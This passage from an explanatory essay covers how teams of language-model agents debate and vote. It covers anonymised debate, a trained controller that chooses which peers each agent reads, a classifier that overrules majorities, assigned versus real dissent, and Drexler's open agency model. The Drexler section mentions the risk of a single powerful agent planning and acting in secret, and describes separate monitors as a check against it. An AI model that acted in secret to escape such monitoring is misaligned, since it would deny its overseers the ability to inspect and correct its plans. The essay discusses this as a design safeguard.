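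Anonymity can also do harm. Choi and colleagues examined five cases in which an agent abandoned a correct answer only in the anonymised debate. In four of them, the agent had weighed all the responses equally and settled on a wrong one. Anonymity also leaves the size of the majority visible, since an agent can still count four unnamed opponents. If one agent is a real expert, its name would be useful information, but the experiment could not test this because the "doctor" in the team was no more accurate than the "assistant".

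### Choosing who reads whom

A team can also cut some of the links between agents. Fixed layouts such as a ring had little effect on accuracy in the earlier experiments. Wu, Song and colleagues (2026), in *Group Perspective Matters*, instead trained a small controller to choose the links afresh in each round. After every round, it works as follows:

1. A text encoder measures how similar each pair of agents' conclusions and reasoning are, on a scale from 0 to 1.
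2. The controller turns these scores into each agent's tendency to consult each peer, and a remaining uncertainty.
3. One trained policy decides which peers each agent will read next.
4. A second policy sets how much randomness each agent will use when it writes.

For step 2, let $e_{ij}$ be the similarity between agents $i$ and $j$, and $V$ the number of agents. Then

$$b_{ij} = \frac{e_{ij}}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}, \qquad u_i = \frac{V}{V + \sum_k e_{ik}}$$

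where $b_{ij}$ is the tendency to consult and $u_i$ the uncertainty. In a team of three, an agent with similarities of 0.9 and 0.6 to its peers has tendencies of 0.20 and 0.13 and an uncertainty of 0.67. Nothing in these numbers indicates who is right. The policies learn what to do with them from practice questions, earning a reward when the team's final answer is correct.

One example was a physics question about how many loops a diagram had, given a factor of $1/(4\pi)^6$. Each loop contributes $1/(4\pi)^2$, so the answer is three. One agent answered three and two answered six. In the next round, the controller showed the first agent no other responses, while the other two saw its response and each other's. One of those two found its mistake, and the other switched to three a round later. In a standard debate, the first agent would have seen both wrong responses in that next round.

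The table compares average accuracy and tokens per question for three copies of Qwen3-8B on four sets of maths problems and four sets of other questions.

| Method | Maths | Tokens | Other questions | Tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Vote over the agents' first answers | 65.2% | 4,500 | 68.2% | 3,000 |
| Vote over 16 answers | 66.6% | 23,700 | 66.9% | 11,900 |
| Standard debate | 65.3% | 33,500 | 65.5% | 24,300 |
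| Regulated debate | 72.3% | 10,900 | 73.7% | 7,600 |

This is one of the strongest results for exchange over voting, since regulated debate beat even the larger vote and used fewer tokens. Wu and colleagues also ran versions in which agents read every peer or none, and both were less accurate, so which peers an agent reads seems to matter. The comparison still favours their method in one respect, because the controller learned from correct answers and the votes had no such training. A selector trained to choose among independent answers would have been a fairer comparison. Regulated debate also did better than other debates in tests on newer models, including Claude Sonnet 4.5, but those tests did not include a vote.

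The controller reduced harmful conformity and made agents more likely to adopt correct answers from the majority. Across four benchmarks, agents that were right but outnumbered switched to the wrong majority answer 23% to 51% of the time in standard debate and 13% to 18% with the controller. Agents that were wrong switched to a correct majority answer 65% to 79% of the time in standard debate and 83% to 95% with the controller. Prompts that only tell agents to resist the majority have not had both effects. Some of these rates must be based on very few cases, though, because correct minorities are rare on a test like GSM8K, where nearly all answers are correct.

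Learned links also beat fixed ones in a team of six agents built on three small models. Average accuracy on three benchmarks was 70.0% with the controller, 58.0% with one agent at the centre and 52.7% in a ring.

The method helps less when the controller was trained on a different kind of question. With GPT-4o-mini, a controller trained on other general questions raised accuracy on TruthfulQA, a test of common misconceptions, from 72.0% in standard debate to 83.5%, while one trained on maths raised it only to 76.0%. Wu and colleagues leave open-ended planning to future work, and it is not obvious how they would train a controller for it without an answer key.

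### Overruling the majority

Another approach lets the debate run and corrects the vote count afterwards. In *Minority Sentinel*, He, Qiao and colleagues (2026) had GPT-4o-mini, Gemini 2.0 Flash and Claude Haiku 4.5 debate 1,754 questions for two rounds. The final vote split two to one on 686 questions, and the lone agent was right on 175 of those.

They trained a classifier built from decision trees to spot these cases. It uses 22 features of the debate, such as how often other agents endorsed each side's reasoning, whether the lone agent kept its position, and how GPT-4o rated the arguments. The system overrules the majority if the estimated chance that the lone agent is right exceeds a threshold.

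| Who decides when to overrule | Right overrulings | Wrong overrulings | Change in accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| The classifier | 39 | 9 | +1.71 points |
| GPT-4o, reading the whole debate | 70 | 94 | −1.37 points |
| Always side with the lone agent | 175 | 511 | −19.16 points |

GPT-4o found more of the suppressed answers but overruled the majority far too readily. He and colleagues attribute this to blind spots it shares with the debaters. Their count may exaggerate the harm, since it seems to include every overruling in which the lone agent was wrong, even though both sides were presumably wrong on some questions. The classifier depended mostly on how the agents had behaved, and it still gained 1.43 points without GPT-4o's ratings.

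This gain is uncertain because He and colleagues chose a separate threshold for each benchmark to maximise the gain on the same questions they scored. A threshold high enough to overrule nobody would have given a gain of zero, so a positive result on all six benchmarks was almost guaranteed. With one threshold for all six, also chosen afterwards, the gain was 1.08 points. The largest gain was on GSM8K, with 11 correct overrulings and no incorrect ones, but the majority vote there scored only 70.8%. GPT-4o-mini alone scored 93.0% in Wu and colleagues' tests, which suggests that He and colleagues' questions were unusually hard or that the answers were misread. The experiment compared the classifier only with the vote after debate, so it does not show that debate and the classifier together beat a vote on the first answers.

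### Assigned and real dissent

A team could appoint a dissenter to keep dissent from disappearing, but in human groups an appointed dissenter is a poor substitute for a real one. *Devil's Advocate versus Authentic Dissent* (Nemeth, Brown and Rogers, 2001) compared members who held a minority view with members who only role-played one. The real dissenters stimulated more and better ideas in the rest of the group.

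When a language-model agent reaches a different answer on its own, its disagreement is some evidence against the majority. If the agent was instructed to object, its disagreement is not evidence, because it would have objected either way, and only its arguments can help. This may be why an assigned dissenter helped GPT-4.1 on hidden profiles but hurt Gemini-2.5-Flash.

Using different models seems to be a better source of dissent than assigning personas. In standard debates on GPQA-Diamond, Wu and colleagues found 40.0% accuracy for three identical copies of Qwen3-8B, 40.7% when the copies had different personas, and 57.3% for three different small models. Some of that gain may come from the added models being better at these questions. By comparison, storing every first answer takes almost no extra resources, and it protects the dissent a team already has.

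### Several proposers and separate evaluators

Shielding a vote from social influence is not enough when the task is to produce a plan, because separately written plans are rarely identical enough to tally as votes. Eric Drexler, of the Centre for the Governance of AI at Oxford, proposed the *open agency model* for such work. Some AI systems draft a variety of plans for a goal that people supply. Others, working independently, compare and criticise the drafts and help people choose. Further systems carry out the chosen plan in small steps with budgets and schedules, while separate monitors report on progress.

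Drexler offers this as an alternative to a single powerful agent that plans and acts in secret. Plans are written out where others can inspect them, people discard most of the drafts, and one system's failure does less damage. He stresses that the model describes roles, and that very capable systems could fill any of them.

His argument is conceptual and assumes independence, but models in separate roles can still make the same errors. A model that both writes and judges the plans may miss the same flaw twice, and Hossain and colleagues found that even judges from different companies share many errors. If proposers read one another's plans too early, they may also give the evaluators several versions of one plan.

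Suppose four agents plan how to move an archive out of an old building over a weekend. Three of them send everything down in the lift. The fourth notices that the lift cannot carry the loaded shelves, and plans for the stairs and an extra day. After reading the others, it adopts the lift. Evaluators who see only the final versions get four polished plans with the same fatal mistake. To prevent this, the team could work in this order:

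1. Every proposer receives all the available facts and writes a draft without seeing another. Nobody can edit these drafts afterwards.
2. The proposers read one another's drafts without names, together with the evaluators' objections. Each may write a revision, but the revision does not replace the draft. One exchange is probably enough.
3. Evaluators built on different models score all the drafts and revisions separately, checking each against the facts and constraints, before they see one another's scores.
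4. People choose, with the first drafts and any objections still in front of them.

If private facts are spread among the agents, they have to pool those facts before step 1, or every sealed draft will lack some of them. Keeping the first drafts also does not guarantee a good choice, since an evaluator may prefer the smoother revision to the rough draft that mentioned the lift.

Researchers have tested parts of this sequence, mostly on questions with fixed answers.

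| Part of the procedure | Questions with fixed answers | Open-ended work |
|---|---|---|
| Separate first answers | Many tests | Essays, research ideas and practical problems |
| Removing names | Choi and colleagues | No test in these studies |
| Controlling who reads whom | Wu and colleagues | Only simple rules, such as showing the least similar drafts |
| Feedback through a mediator | No test of later rounds against known answers | Risk estimates, compared only with human panels |
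| Overruling a majority | He and colleagues | No test in these studies |
| Choosing among first drafts and revisions together | No test in these studies | No test in these studies |

Researchers could fill the last row with a fairly simple experiment. They could set planning tasks with limits on weight, cost and time that a program can check. Some evaluators would choose from the revisions alone, and others from the revisions and the sealed first drafts. The researchers could then count how often the exchange led to revisions that broke a limit one of the first drafts had met, and how often the evaluators who could see that draft chose it.
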